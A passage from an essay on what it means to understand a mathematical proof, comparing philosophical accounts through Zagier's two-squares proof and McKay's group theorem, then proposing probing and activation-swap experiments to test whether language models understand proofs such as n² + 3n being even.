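The three-case rule fixes (1, 1, 3) and exchanges the other two. Swapping y and z fixes (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4·1·1 = 3² + 2².

The general proof is not much harder to check. In the first case, (x + 2z)² + 4z(y − x − z) expands to x² + 4yz, so the new triple is also in S, and the other two cases work the same way. The rule leaves out x = y − z and x = 2y, but these would make p equal to (y + z)² or 4y(y + z), and neither is prime. A fixed point must come from the middle case, where 2y − x = x, so y = x and p = x(x + 4z). Since p is prime, x = 1 and z = k.

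A reader who knows school algebra can check every step and still have no idea where x² + 4yz or the three-case rule came from. The computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote in *Happy St. Patrick's Day and Sum of Squares* (2009) that the proof clearly works when you read it carefully, "but if you look away it seems magical".

### Understanding as a bundle of abilities

In a 2008 paper, Avigad listed eleven abilities that people may have in mind when they say that someone understands a proof, and Hamami and Morris reproduce the list. One is the ability to fill in details and answer a skeptic's challenges, which a careful checker already has. The others require more than careful checking. A reader who understands may be able to outline the proof, separate its key points from the routine ones, or explain why certain steps are natural. They may be able to restate the proof in different terms, give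 examples, draw a diagram, generalize the result, or see the argument as an adaptation of a simpler one. They may also know where the proof needs each assumption, or be able to calculate something that the theorem only shows to exist.

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) apply three of these abilities to Zagier's proof. A reader who can identify the key step will choose the claim that the three-case rule has exactly one fixed point, and will treat the check that the rule is an involution as routine. A reader who can motivate the proof can explain why anyone would look at x² + 4yz. A reader who can outline the proof will say that it counts the same set in two ways. Gupta and Pruthi argue that tracking each logical state of the proof and each step between states would not give a reader any of these abilities. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test any readers or models.

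Some of the other abilities are easier to test, because the reader has to produce something that the text doesn't contain. For example, a reader who understands the proof can explain why it fails when p is not prime. The number 21 has the form 4k + 1 but is not prime, and it is not a sum of two squares. A fixed point of the three-case rule now needs x(x + 4z) = 21, which has two solutions because 21 is both 1 × 21 and 3 × 7. The rule therefore fixes (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1), so S has an even number of triples (four), and the swap need not have a fixed point. The proof also fails for 7, which is prime but not of the form 4k + 1, because S is empty.

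Or take the ability to calculate what the theorem says exists. The proof seems to give no way of finding the two squares except to list S. But a reader who sees how the two involutions fit together can start from (1, 1, k) and apply them in turn, beginning with the swap. For 17 this gives

(1, 1, 4) → (1, 4, 1) → (3, 1, 2) → (3, 2, 1) → (1, 2, 2),

and the swap leaves the last triple alone, so 17 = 1² + 4². This always works. Each rule undoes itself, so the chain can't run into its own middle and start going round in a loop. It has to stop at another fixed point, and the three-case rule has no others.

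Avigad's 2026 restatement adds an even more demanding ability, discovering the proof "and others like it". A fair test for Zagier's proof is to ask whether an object with an even number of symmetries must have an even number that undo themselves when repeated, as a reflection does. A reader who has absorbed the pairing idea can see at once that it must. Pairing each symmetry with the one that undoes it gives an involution whose fixed points are the symmetries that undo themselves. The rest come in pairs, so an even total leaves an even number of fixed points. An equilateral triangle, for example, has six symmetries. The two rotations undo each other, and the other four (three reflections and doing nothing) undo themselves.

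The 2026 version also covers more than proofs. Avigad thinks of mathematical reasoning as moving through states of knowledge towards a goal, and of understanding as the abilities that make this go well. He argues that when we say a student understands the concept of a group, we have a "bundle of abilities" in mind. The student can state the definition, come up with examples, tell different kinds of groups apart and apply theorems about them. We expect a different bundle from an expert. This makes understanding vague and dependent on context, which Avigad accepts because ordinary talk about understanding is too.

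He once considered describing understanding as a collection of step-by-step methods, but now thinks that is too fine-grained. A reader may be able to settle a question about numbers just by recognizing it as a case of a general result in algebra, and how the reader recognizes it doesn't matter. He still thinks that some abilities are made up of others, as adding long numbers depends on adding single digits. He thinks the question of how a brain or a network produces these abilities belongs to other sciences.

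The list is useful because an observer can turn most of its items into tasks. But it doesn't rank the abilities by importance or specify how many are enough, and it includes no reason why these eleven go together. Hamami and Morris have an explanation for at least some of them.

### The plan behind a proof

Hamami and Morris borrow their idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studies how people organize what they do. Someone who intends to build a house has to break that intention into narrower ones, such as digging the foundations and bringing materials to the site. A person proving a theorem does the same, except that every intention is to establish some statement from others. An intention is *to infer* if they can carry it out in a single step of deduction, and *to show* if they first have to break it into parts.

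A proof plan is then a tree whose root is the intention to show the theorem. Each intention to show branches into an ordered list of further intentions, called a subplan, and the branches end in intentions to infer. Carrying out these inferences in the tree's order produces the sequence of steps in the written proof.

Their simplest example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The proof's author first plans to show this for even n, show it for odd n, and then infer that it holds for all n. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k). If n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Someone checking the proof reaches the inference about all n only at the end, but it was part of the author's plan from the start.

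On this account, understanding a proof has two parts. *Tracking* means reconstructing the tree by seeing which steps serve which goals. *Rationality* means reproducing the decisions, so that for each intention to show, the reader can reason their own way from the goal to the subplan. Both are easy in the example, since treating even and odd numbers separately is a standard method.

The plan of Zagier's proof looks roughly like this:

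- Show that p is a sum of two squares.
  - Show that S has an odd number of triples.
    - Show that the three-case rule is an involution on S.
    - Show that (1, 1, k) is its only fixed point.
    - Infer that S has an odd number of triples.
  - Infer that swapping y and z fixes some triple.
  - Infer that p = x² + (2y)² for that triple.

Most readers could track the proof well enough to draw this tree after a second reading, but they can't reproduce the decisions to use the set S and the three-case rule. This diagnosis is more exact than saying they can't motivate the proof, and it suggests what to tell them.

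*The tiny proof that primes 1 mod 4 are sums of two squares* (2023) is one attempt to show how someone might have come up with the argument. The choice of S is the easier decision to recover. We want to solve p = x² + (2y)² = x² + 4y². If we let the two y's differ, we get x² + 4yz = p, which has easy solutions such as (1, 1, k). We want a solution that doesn't change when y and z are swapped. There must be one if the total number of solutions is odd, so it is natural to try to prove that the number is odd.

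The three-case rule makes sense with a picture. Each triple (x, y, z) describes a square of side x with four equal rectangles arranged around it like the sails of a windmill. Each rectangle starts at a corner of the square, with its edge of length y along the square's side and its edge of length z pointing outwards. The whole shape has area x² + 4yz = p. Usually there is exactly one other way to cut the same outline into a square and four equal rectangles, and the three-case rule gives the measurements of that other cut. When p = 13, a 3 × 3 square with a 1 × 1 square on each side (3, 1, 1) has the same outline as a 1 × 1 square with four 3 × 1 strips around it (1, 3, 1). The exception is a cross with arms as wide as its central square, which can be cut in only one way and is therefore a fixed point. If the cross has prime area, its central square must have side 1.

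A reader who knows this picture no longer has to take the rule on trust, and could work out its three cases from the picture. Whether Heath-Brown or Zagier thought of it this way doesn't matter much here, because Hamami and Morris allow that a reader may understand a proof in a way its author did not intend, as long as the reader's plan is rational.

### How much of a proof someone understands

Readers rarely reconstruct a proof's whole plan, so Hamami and Morris treat understanding as a matter of degree, measured by the share of the plan that the reader has rationally reconstructed. This approach locates the gaps in a reader's understanding, but the number can be misleading.

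The tree for Zagier's proof has four intentions to show, so there are four decisions to reproduce. A reader who can account for the lower two (checking the rule and finding its fixed points) but not for the choice of S or of the rule has half the decisions. If we spell out the check by adding a separate goal for each of the three cases, the tree has seven intentions to show, and the same reader can account for five of them, or 71%, without having learned anything.

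Hamami and Morris suggest giving more weight to harder decisions. This would help, but most of the score would then depend on the weights, and they don't say how to set them. They also leave it to future studies to determine how high a score people require before they say that someone understands. For now, the account is more useful for identifying which part of a proof a reader doesn't understand than for measuring how much of it they do.

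### A failure of understanding and its cure

Hamami and Morris test their account on a proof about finite groups that James McKay published in 1959. The symmetries of a triangle form one such group. McKay's proof shows that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then the number of elements that give the identity (for a triangle, doing nothing) when p copies are combined is a multiple of p.

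McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product, taken in order, is the identity. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, since we can choose the first p − 1 elements freely and the last must be the inverse of their product. He puts two lists in the same class if one is a rotation of the other, as (b, c, a) is of (a, b, c). If all the elements of a list are equal, it is alone in its class. Otherwise its class has exactly p members, because p is prime. Let r be the number of classes with one list and s the number with p lists. Then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides both sp and nᵖ⁻¹, it divides r, which is the number of elements x with xᵖ = 1.

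A reader can check all this and still ask why McKay chose those lists, why he rotated them, and how he thought of counting them in two ways. Hamami and Morris attribute this to a failure to reproduce the first decision in the plan, and say the reader can remedy it with McKay's own introduction, which describes the case p = 2. Each row of the group's multiplication table contains the identity exactly once, so a table with an even number of rows contains an even number of identities. If ab is the identity then so is ba, so the identities off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs. The number on the diagonal is therefore also even, and these mark the elements that are their own inverses. In the table for the triangle, four of the six identities are on the diagonal.

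This restates the pairing argument about symmetries as a table. McKay's lists generalize the pairs (a, b) whose product is the identity, and his rotations generalize swapping a and b. A reader who had seen the small case could plausibly have thought of the general one.

The diagnosis is convincing, but it is weak evidence for the account. Hamami and Morris imagined the puzzled reader and did not give the proof to anyone. They also identified the failure by the reader's questions about why McKay made his choices, and the rationality part more or less requires being able to answer such questions. Stronger evidence would come from giving McKay's introduction to half of a group of students and comparing the two halves on tasks that don't mention plans.

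### What the plan leaves out

Hamami and Morris treat a proof as a sequence of deductions, though they acknowledge that real proofs also include acts such as making an assumption or doing a computation. They also accept that understanding a proof may involve more than reconstructing its plan, or that there may be other kinds of understanding.

They also go through Avigad's eleven abilities and claim to explain five: outlining the proof, picking out its key points, motivating it, knowing where it needs each assumption, and relating it to a simpler proof. They attribute four others to general mathematical skill: recasting the proof, giving examples, calculating what the theorem says exists, and drawing diagrams. They say the remaining two, filling in details and offering generalizations, belong with checking.

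Generalizing seems to take more than general skill. A reader who understands the norm proof can easily guess the result about a² + 2b², but checking the expansion proof line by line gives no hint of it. Calculation may not be just general skill either. Finding 17 = 1² + 4² by alternating the two involutions requires understanding how the proof works, and very little other skill.

Hamami and Morris regard their account and Avigad's as compatible, since theirs describes the process of coming to understand a proof and his describes the resulting state. That is mostly right, but the two accounts differ on how much a reader must be able to do when the proof or its plan is changed. Hamami and Morris don't require a reader to be able to say what would happen, and expect only that a sufficiently expert reader usually could. For Avigad, being able to handle such changes is a large part of understanding.

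### Understanding why a theorem is true

Both accounts so far are mainly about understanding a proof. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills asks what it takes to understand why something is the case, in any subject. She argues that besides correctly believing that it holds for a certain reason, you have to grasp the relationship between the reason and the result well enough to have it "under your control". Someone with this control can explain the result, do the same in similar cases, and draw the right conclusion when told the reason.

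Suppose a student has learned the prime-factor proof that √2 is irrational. If the student can't say whether the same reasoning applies to √12, they know the reason but don't control it. Hills's account, like Avigad's, relies on abilities, but the abilities in hers concern a fact and its reason rather than a proof.

D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, instead define explanation in terms of understanding. In their view, a piece of mathematics explains something if it gives people the right kind of understanding, which it does by meeting an "explanatory objective". They sort these objectives into four overlapping families: seeing the big picture, grasping something intuitively, finding out what depends on what, and accounting for surprises. On this account, Steiner, Kitcher and Lange each describe one way to explain, and are wrong only in treating it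 as the only way.

D'Alessandro and Lehet hold that whether a proof meets a given objective is a matter of fact, not taste, and that a reader can be wrong about it. They also reject the idea that explanatory understanding is just a large amount of well-organized knowledge, which is roughly what Inglis and Mejía Ramos had proposed. Readers who know almost nothing else about calculator numbers still learn from the algebraic proof why 37 divides them all. Graph theorists know a great deal about coloring maps, and the computer proof of the four-color theorem uses much of it, but they still say they don't know why four colors are enough.

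D'Alessandro and Lehet's account also offers a reason why mathematicians preferred a short prose argument to the same argument in two columns. They suggest that people with no particular objective look for reasons that are clear and easy to take in. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new proofs. The account's weak point is that the objectives share no single feature, so deciding whether a reader has understood requires knowing what the reader wanted to find out.

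### Same reader, different verdicts

A number theorist might have used involutions for years without ever seeing where Zagier's three-case rule comes from. She can outline the proof, name its key step, say what fails for 21, and find the squares for 17. By Avigad's standard, she understands the proof well but lacks one ability. On Hamami and Morris's account, she has failed to reproduce the decision that the whole argument depends on, and a sensible weighting might give her a rather low score.

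Suppose a student's teacher has explained the windmill picture and the reason for relaxing x² + 4y². The student can justify every decision in the plan, but when he meets the question about symmetries that undo themselves, he doesn't think to pair them off. Hamami and Morris would apparently have to say that he understands the proof fully, while Avigad would say that he lacks something important. Hamami and Morris could fairly answer that the student is only repeating his teacher's reasons, and that their account requires him to reach each subplan by his own reasoning. But this makes their account much harder to apply, because a recited reason and a reconstructed one can sound the same. The natural way to tell them apart is to change the problem, which tests him for the kind of abilities on Avigad's list.

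A third reader passes all these tests and still asks why primes of the form 4k + 1 are sums of two squares. Hamami and Morris can say that she understands the proof and that her question is about the theorem. Hills would probably also credit her with some understanding of the theorem, since she can use the argument to account for new cases. For D'Alessandro and Lehet, it depends on what she wants to know. If she wants to know how the result fits into the rest of number theory, Zagier's proof won't help her much. It might help her more to learn that 13 factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) in the Gaussian integers, that every prime of the form 4k + 1 factors this way, and that 7 doesn't.

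Hills could also disagree with D'Alessandro and Lehet. Suppose someone follows the algebraic proof about calculator numbers, sees that it relies on the even spacing of the digits, and correctly recognizes that this answers their question. But they have no idea whether 37 also divides 135531, whose digits are evenly spaced too. Hills would doubt that they understand why the result holds, because they can't extend the reason to a similar case. D'Alessandro and Lehet say they don't assume understanding consists of abilities, so they could count this person as having understood.

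## What would these accounts predict about a model's activations?

Steiner, Kitcher, Lange, and Hamami and Morris wrote about proofs and people. To get a prediction about a model's activations from their accounts, we have to assume that if a reader understands a proof by grasping some structure in it, then something inside the reader represents that structure and affects what the reader does next. This assumption seems plausible, but a philosopher could accept any of the accounts without accepting it.

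The predictions about proofs are therefore new proposals, but they can be tested with methods that researchers have already used on arithmetic, word puzzles and short texts. A few researchers have tested nearly the same predictions.

### Two proofs that n² + 3n is even

The theorem that Hamami and Morris use as their simplest example, that n² + 3n is always even, is small enough to carry through every test. One proof treats even and odd numbers as separate cases:

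> Let n be a whole number. If n is even, n² and 3n are both even. If n is odd, n² and 3n are both odd. Either way, their sum, n² + 3n, is even.

Another proof uses factors:

> Let n be a whole number. The expression n² + 3n factors as n(n + 3). One of n and n + 3 is even and the other is odd. A product with an even factor is even, so n² + 3n is even.

Counting each formula as one word, both proofs have 36 words, and their vocabulary is similar.

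The theorem depends only on 3 being odd. If any whole number k replaces 3, the expression becomes n² + kn = n(n + k), which is even for every n exactly when k is odd. If k is odd, the factors differ in parity (one is even and the other odd), so the product is always even. If k is even, the factors are both even or both odd, so the product is even exactly when n is. With k = 4, for example, the claim fails at n = 1, because 1 + 4 = 5 is odd.

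The case proof relies on the same fact, since 3n is odd for odd n only because 3 is odd. A reader can easily miss this, though, and the factor proof makes it easier to see. Suppose that a panel of mathematicians agrees and judges the factor proof more explanatory. (It might not. The case proof is short and clear, and a version with more algebra would probably do worse.)

### Reading a property and swapping it

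The simplest probe is linear. It calculates

w·x + b,

where x is the list of activations at some point in the network, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A probe for parity could answer "odd" when the total is positive and "even" when it is negative. With only two activations, w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, the activations (3, 1) give 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer is "odd". The activations (1, 2) give 1 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5, so the answer is "even". Researchers fit w and b to labeled examples and then test the probe on new ones.

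An obvious first experiment is to train a probe to tell whether the coefficient in n² + kn is odd. Success would show very little, because if the activations contain a separate code for each digit, the probe can work out parity from a copy of the question by giving positive weights to the codes for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and negative weights to the rest. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared prompts that differed in a single word or digit, and every difference changed the activations at the end of the prompt. Testing the probe on coefficients left out of its training data, such as 46 and 57, helps to rule out copying. But the model could still represent that 57 is odd without using this fact to follow the proof.

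To test whether the model uses a property, researchers can perform an interchange intervention. They run the model on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run (the donor) into the other (the receiver), and let the receiver finish. The result is informative only if they have a prediction to compare it with, and causal abstraction supplies one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with a simple description of a calculation that has a few variables, such as "the parity of n". They pair each variable with some part of the network. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if changes to the network always have the effects that the description predicts:

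τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(description after change ω(i)).

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the variables, and ω translates a change to the activations into a change to the variables.

One of their examples is a tiny network that compares inputs, and part of it can be applied to the factor proof. Let x₁ be the parity of n and x₂ the parity of n + k, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. Two units calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). For k = 3 and n = 1, the factors are 1 and 4, and the units output (1, 0). For k = 3 and n = 2, the factors are 2 and 5, and they output (0, 1). For k = 4 and n = 1, the factors are 1 and 5, both odd, and they output (0, 0). The variable "the factors differ in parity" is true exactly when the two units have different values, and it can't always be determined from one unit alone. Copying (0, 0) into the run with k = 3 and n = 1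 should make the rest of the network continue as if the factors had the same parity.

In networks that learn from data, a variable usually extends over many neurons that also do other things. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations and swap only the part that lies along them. Their score for a description is

(swaps that come out as predicted) / (all swaps).

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100% means the description abstracts the network exactly, and a lower score measures how good an approximation the description is. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general theory.

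Swaps can distinguish between methods that always give the same answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a faithful explanation of a network has to match its internal steps as well as its outputs. Suppose we ask a model whether n² + kn is even for particular values of n and k. It could find the parities of n and n + k and answer "even" unless both are odd, as in the factor proof. Or it could find the parities of n² and kn and answer "even" if they match, as in the case proof. The table gives the answers we expect if we swap the parity of n + k in a model that uses factors, or the parity of kn in a model that uses sums.

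| Receiver | Donor | Answer if the model uses factors | Answer if the model uses sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, k = 3 | n = 2, k = 3 | odd | odd |
| n = 1, k = 3 | n = 2, k = 4 | even | odd |
| n = 2, k = 3 | n = 1, k = 3 | even | odd |
| n = 1, k = 4 | n = 1, k = 3 | even | even |

If the donor is the pair with n = 2 and k = 4, then n + k is 6, so a model that uses factors would multiply 1 by an even number. The product kn is 8, so a model that uses sums would add an even number to 1.

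Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) compared descriptions in this way in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained the small language model GPT-2 to add three numbers, X + Y + Z. In the middle layers, the description in which the model adds X and Y first, and then Z, scored higher than those that start with another pair, although it was only partly accurate. The description in which the model adds all three numbers at once scored 100% in every layer, but only because it has no intermediate step that could be wrong. A high score therefore means little unless the description could easily have failed. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) worked out in advance what probes and swaps would show for each of two methods a model might use, one of which relies on parity.

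For proofs, we could have a model read either the case proof or the factor proof and then ask it about particular numbers. If the factor description scores higher after the factor proof than after the case proof, reading the proof has changed how the model reaches its answers. If the scores are the same, the model may have its own method. That method could be a way of understanding the theorem, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model understood the proof.

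### Change the property, change the theorem

In the factor proof, Steiner's characterizing property could be that the coefficient 3 is odd, or that n and n + 3 differ in parity. The choice makes no difference here, because n and n + k differ in parity exactly when k is odd, but in other theorems a researcher would have to choose.

Steiner's account predicts that a model that understands the factor proof encodes this property, and that changing the encoded property leads the model to conclude the theorem that follows from the new one. After the proof, we could ask the model to choose between four statements about the expression: it is always even, always odd, even exactly when n is even, or even exactly when n is odd. For n² + 3n, the answer is "always even". If we change the encoded property so that the factors have the same parity, the answer should become "even exactly when n is even".

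A swap might also copy the donor's conclusion into the receiver instead of the property. To tell these apart, take a donor that adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them. The sum n + (n + 3) is always odd, and the reason is again that n and n + 3 differ in parity. Now insert the property from that run into a run on n(n + 4), for which the correct answer is "even exactly when n is even". Three outcomes are easy to interpret:

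- If the swap carries the property, the answer changes to "always even".
- If it carries the donor's conclusion, the answer changes to "always odd".
- If it carries nothing that the model uses, the answer stays the same.

The swap should also leave the coefficient unchanged. If we ask for the value of the expression at n = 1, the model should still answer 5. If it answers 4, the swap has probably replaced the number 4 itself with 3, and the model is answering a different question.

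Some swaps should have no effect, such as inserting the property from n + (n + 6) into the run on n(n + 4). These swaps are useful controls, but they can inflate the score. If they make up half of all swaps, a model that never reacts to a swap scores 50%. Researchers should report them separately from the swaps that should have an effect.

Mistakes the model makes on its own are also informative. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for part of a system to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses this information, and it can be wrong. Suppose a question asks about n² + cn, where c is the number of primes below 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), so c is even. If the model miscounts and the feature thought to encode the parity of c registers "odd", the model should conclude that the expression is always even. Errors that follow the feature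 in this way would be good evidence that it stands for parity in the model's reasoning.

If the answer never changes, or changes just as often when researchers swap random directions, that is evidence against the model understanding the proof in Steiner's sense. The evidence is stronger if swapping all the activations at the same place does change the answer. Otherwise, the researchers may have been looking in the wrong part of the network.

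### One circuit for many theorems

Kitcher's account is about whole sets of derivations. Applied to a single reader, it suggests that someone who sees that several theorems have the same argument pattern will work through them in the same way. Applied to a model, it predicts that the model will use the same circuit for theorems with the same pattern.

The factor proof follows the pattern "one of these factors must be a multiple of ___, so their product is too". The same pattern also proves that n(n + 4)(n + 8) is always a multiple of 3, such as 45 at n = 1 and 120 at n = 2. The three factors leave different remainders on division by 3, so one of them must leave remainder 0. This works because the gap between factors, 4, is not a multiple of 3, just as n(n + 3) is always even because its gap, 3, is not a multiple of 2. The argument fails with a gap of 3, since n(n + 3)(n + 6) is 28 at n =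 1, which is not a multiple of 3.

For comparison, we need a theorem with the same conclusion as the one about n² + 3n but a different pattern, such as the theorem that 4n + 6 is always even because it equals 2(2n + 3). The circuit for n² + 3n should share more with the circuit for n(n + 4)(n + 8) than with the circuit for 4n + 6. Without this comparison, researchers could confuse a shared argument with a shared way of answering. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, where both tasks had yes-or-no answers.

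Counting the parts that circuits share is not a reliable test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B that were in the circuits for every task it compared, so some overlap means little. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to each task, but few neurons recurred even between examples of the same task.

Small overlap doesn't rule out a shared computation, either. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, gave the model Qwen2.5-7B questions about moving one or two steps forwards or backwards in a cycle, such as weekdays, months or musical notes. For each of seven kinds of cycle, they found a small set of neurons that supported the answers. In a typical pair of sets, only about 12% of the combined neurons were in both.

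They then switched off one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, which weakened its preference for the correct answer. Next, they gave those neurons the activations they had during a run on the first task. This restored much more of the lost preference when that run used the same move (say, two steps forwards) than when it used a different one, a difference of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. So circuits with few neurons in common could still use each other's results if they performed the same operation.

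Researchers could test Kitcher's prediction with the same design. They would disrupt a model while it judges whether n² + 3n is always even, then insert activations from runs on the other theorems. Activations from a theorem with the same argument pattern should restore the judgment better than those from 4n + 6. *Assign and Add* (2026) offers a simpler precedent. It compared matched and mismatched additions and found that a network apparently used the same circuit to add numbers and to add variables that stood for them.

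If the same-pattern donor did no better, that would be evidence that the model hasn't unified the theorems. It would be weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand the proof about n² + 3n, since people can understand a proof before they notice where else it applies.

### Odd and even cases as one case

Lange would first ask what is striking about the theorem. One answer is that odd and even numbers behave the same. The case proof establishes this, but it may leave a reader wondering whether it is a coincidence that both cases work out. There is also a symmetry that connects them. If we let n be negative as well, replacing n with −3 − n leaves the expression unchanged:

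(−3 − n)² + 3(−3 − n) = (−3 − n)(−n) = n(n + 3).

For example, n = 1 and n = −4 both give 4, while n = 2 and n = −5 both give 10. Because 3 is odd, n and −3 − n always have opposite parity. Each odd case therefore has the same value as some even case, so the two halves of the case proof are really the same. If the coefficient is 4, the replacement is −4 − n, which has the same parity as n, so the symmetry remains but no longer connects odd numbers with even ones.

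The factor proof implicitly uses this symmetry, since the replacement swaps the two factors (apart from their signs) and it doesn't matter which is even. On Lange's account, a model that understands why the theorem holds should use the symmetry internally. We could check whether its activations are more alike for n = 1 and n = −4 than for other pairs of numbers, and whether swapping the activations for the two factors leaves its later steps unchanged.

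Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, ran a similar test on small networks they had trained to calculate in groups. In one experiment, they tested whether networks that added numbers that start again from 0 after 99 had learned that a + b equals b + a. The activations for a + b and b + a might be alike only because the answers are equal, so the researchers also compared activations for other pairs of sums with equal answers. The activations for a + b and b + a were more alike than those for the other pairs, which is some evidence that the networks used the symmetry. However, when the sums involved a number missing from the training data, the two orders often led to different answers.

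The test for n² + 3n needs the same control. At most two values of n give the same result, so the comparison has to use a different expression. For example, n² + 3n at n = 1 and n² at n = 2 both equal 4.

*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network can produce perfectly symmetric answers from internal states that don't reflect the symmetry at all, so correct answers alone can't show that a model uses a symmetry. A network can also follow a symmetric method while changing how it encodes the quantities from layer to layer, so a failure to find similar activations is weak evidence against understanding.

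It would be more telling if researchers could disable a model's judgments about odd n without affecting those about even n, which would suggest that the model treats the two cases as unrelated facts. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, similarly argues that a model that understands addition should use equivalent circuits whether the longer number comes first or second. The model gemma-2-2b didn't, and in some cases its accuracy differed by more than 20% between the two orders.

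### A plan before the text

On Hamami and Morris's account, the case proof has this plan:

- Show that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n.
  - Show it for even n.
    - Infer that n² and 3n are both even.
    - Infer that their sum is even.
  - Show it for odd n.
    - Infer that n² and 3n are both odd.
    - Infer that their sum is even.
  - Infer it for every n.

If a model tracks the plan, a probe should be able to detect during the even case that the odd case is still to come. That result alone would be very weak evidence, because texts that contain "if n is even" usually go on to "if n is odd", and a model could predict the phrase from that pattern without tracking the plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make the same point with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs even though the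 model would not be planning.

They therefore say that a model plans a word only if a representation of that word in its activations causes it both to write the word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". In the largest model they analyzed this way, Qwen-3 14B, a feature for "accountant" was already active before the model wrote "an". When they switched off such features, the model became less likely to choose "an".

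Other researchers use similar standards. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that suppressing the feature for a future word also change at least one of the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can find information about later text from places where changing the activations affects what the model writes.

We propose applying these standards to the goals of a proof. In the factor proof, a model that aims for two factors of different parity should write n² + 3n = n(n + 3) because of that aim. If researchers remove the representation of the aim, the model should stop factoring the expression in the proof but still be able to factor it when asked directly.

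A swap can also test whether the model can turn a goal into a suitable subplan, which is roughly what Hamami and Morris's rationality condition requires. Suppose a model is about to prove by cases that n² + 3n is even, and researchers replace its goal with one from a proof that n³ + 2n is a multiple of 3. The natural plan for the new goal has three cases, for numbers that leave remainders 0, 1 and 2 on division by 3. If the model starts to write three cases, it has formed a suitable subplan for the new goal. The run that supplies the new goal has to stop before its text mentions any cases, or the swap might just copy them.

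Subgoals are harder to identify than words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that finding active concepts doesn't reveal which proposition a system represents, or whether it treats that proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. "n² + 3n is even for odd n" is a goal early in the case proof and an established result by the end. A probe for goals should respond to this statement early in the proof but not at the end, even though the mathematical content is the same.

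Training such probes takes many labeled proofs. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) describes a method that could supply them. Language models divide each proof into segments, usually three to eight, write a sentence about the plan behind each segment, and check that the sentences form a coherent guide. Mathematicians would still have to check a sample, since otherwise one model would be judged only by labels from another.

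Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, found directions in the activations of proof-writing models that they associated with informal reasoning. Adjusting the activations along these directions improved the models' formal proofs without further training. This improvement does not show that the directions represent subgoals.

If a probe can find the subgoals but changing them has no effect on later steps, the plan is probably not guiding the proof. The same is true if the probe can find a subgoal only after the model has started to carry it out in the text.

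### What the tests have in common

The accounts disagree about which structure matters, but a test of any of them should meet five requirements:

1. The model's activations encode the structure, and not just the words or numbers from which someone could work it out.
2. The model uses the structure, so changing it changes the later steps or conclusions in the predicted way.
3. The structure is distinct from the mere validity of the steps.
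4. It carries over to new theorems where the same reasoning applies.
5. It is present before the text spells it out.

The full list of requirements is a proposal, but most of them have precedents. The paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard covers encoding and use, and Beckmann and Queloz add that a feature should respond only to the property it supposedly stands for. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity roughly means that the same representation works across different subjects, which resembles the requirement about new theorems. The paper treats all four standards as matters of degree, which seems sensible for understanding too. The studies of planning look for a representation before the word appears.

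The requirement about validity has the least experimental support. Gupta and Pruthi defend it with arguments and examples. In one example, from Douglas Hofstadter, a network of falling dominoes tests whether 641 is prime. Someone who only traces which domino knocks over which can explain each fall, but will miss that a certain domino never falls because 641 is prime. One could object that "641 is prime" is just another state to track. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if any abstract fact can count as a state, the claim that a model tracks states becomes hard to refute. Claims that a model understands an argument could become hard to refute in the same way if researchers search the activations first and decide afterwards which structure they were looking for. They should name the structure and the predicted effects of changing it before running the experiment.

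### Matched proofs and other controls

The main experiment would use many pairs of matched proofs like the two about n² + 3n, with a panel clearly preferring one proof in each pair. Researchers would give the model each proof in a separate run, then compare the activations and the effects of the swaps. A difference that appears across many such pairs is unlikely to be due to length or vocabulary.

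The wording still needs care. If the factor proof contained the phrase "because 3 is odd" and the case proof didn't, a probe could detect the characterizing property from that phrase alone. Neither text mentions that 3 is odd, so the model would have to supply that fact.

A second set of texts would say the same things in other words, for example with "integer" for "whole number" or "the product of n and n + 3" for n(n + 3). The structure should survive this change, but the activations won't be identical. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of prompting a model to do the same task and found that they shared, on average, 73% of one class of components. Researchers should therefore check whether activations differ more between the two proofs than between each proof and its own rewording.

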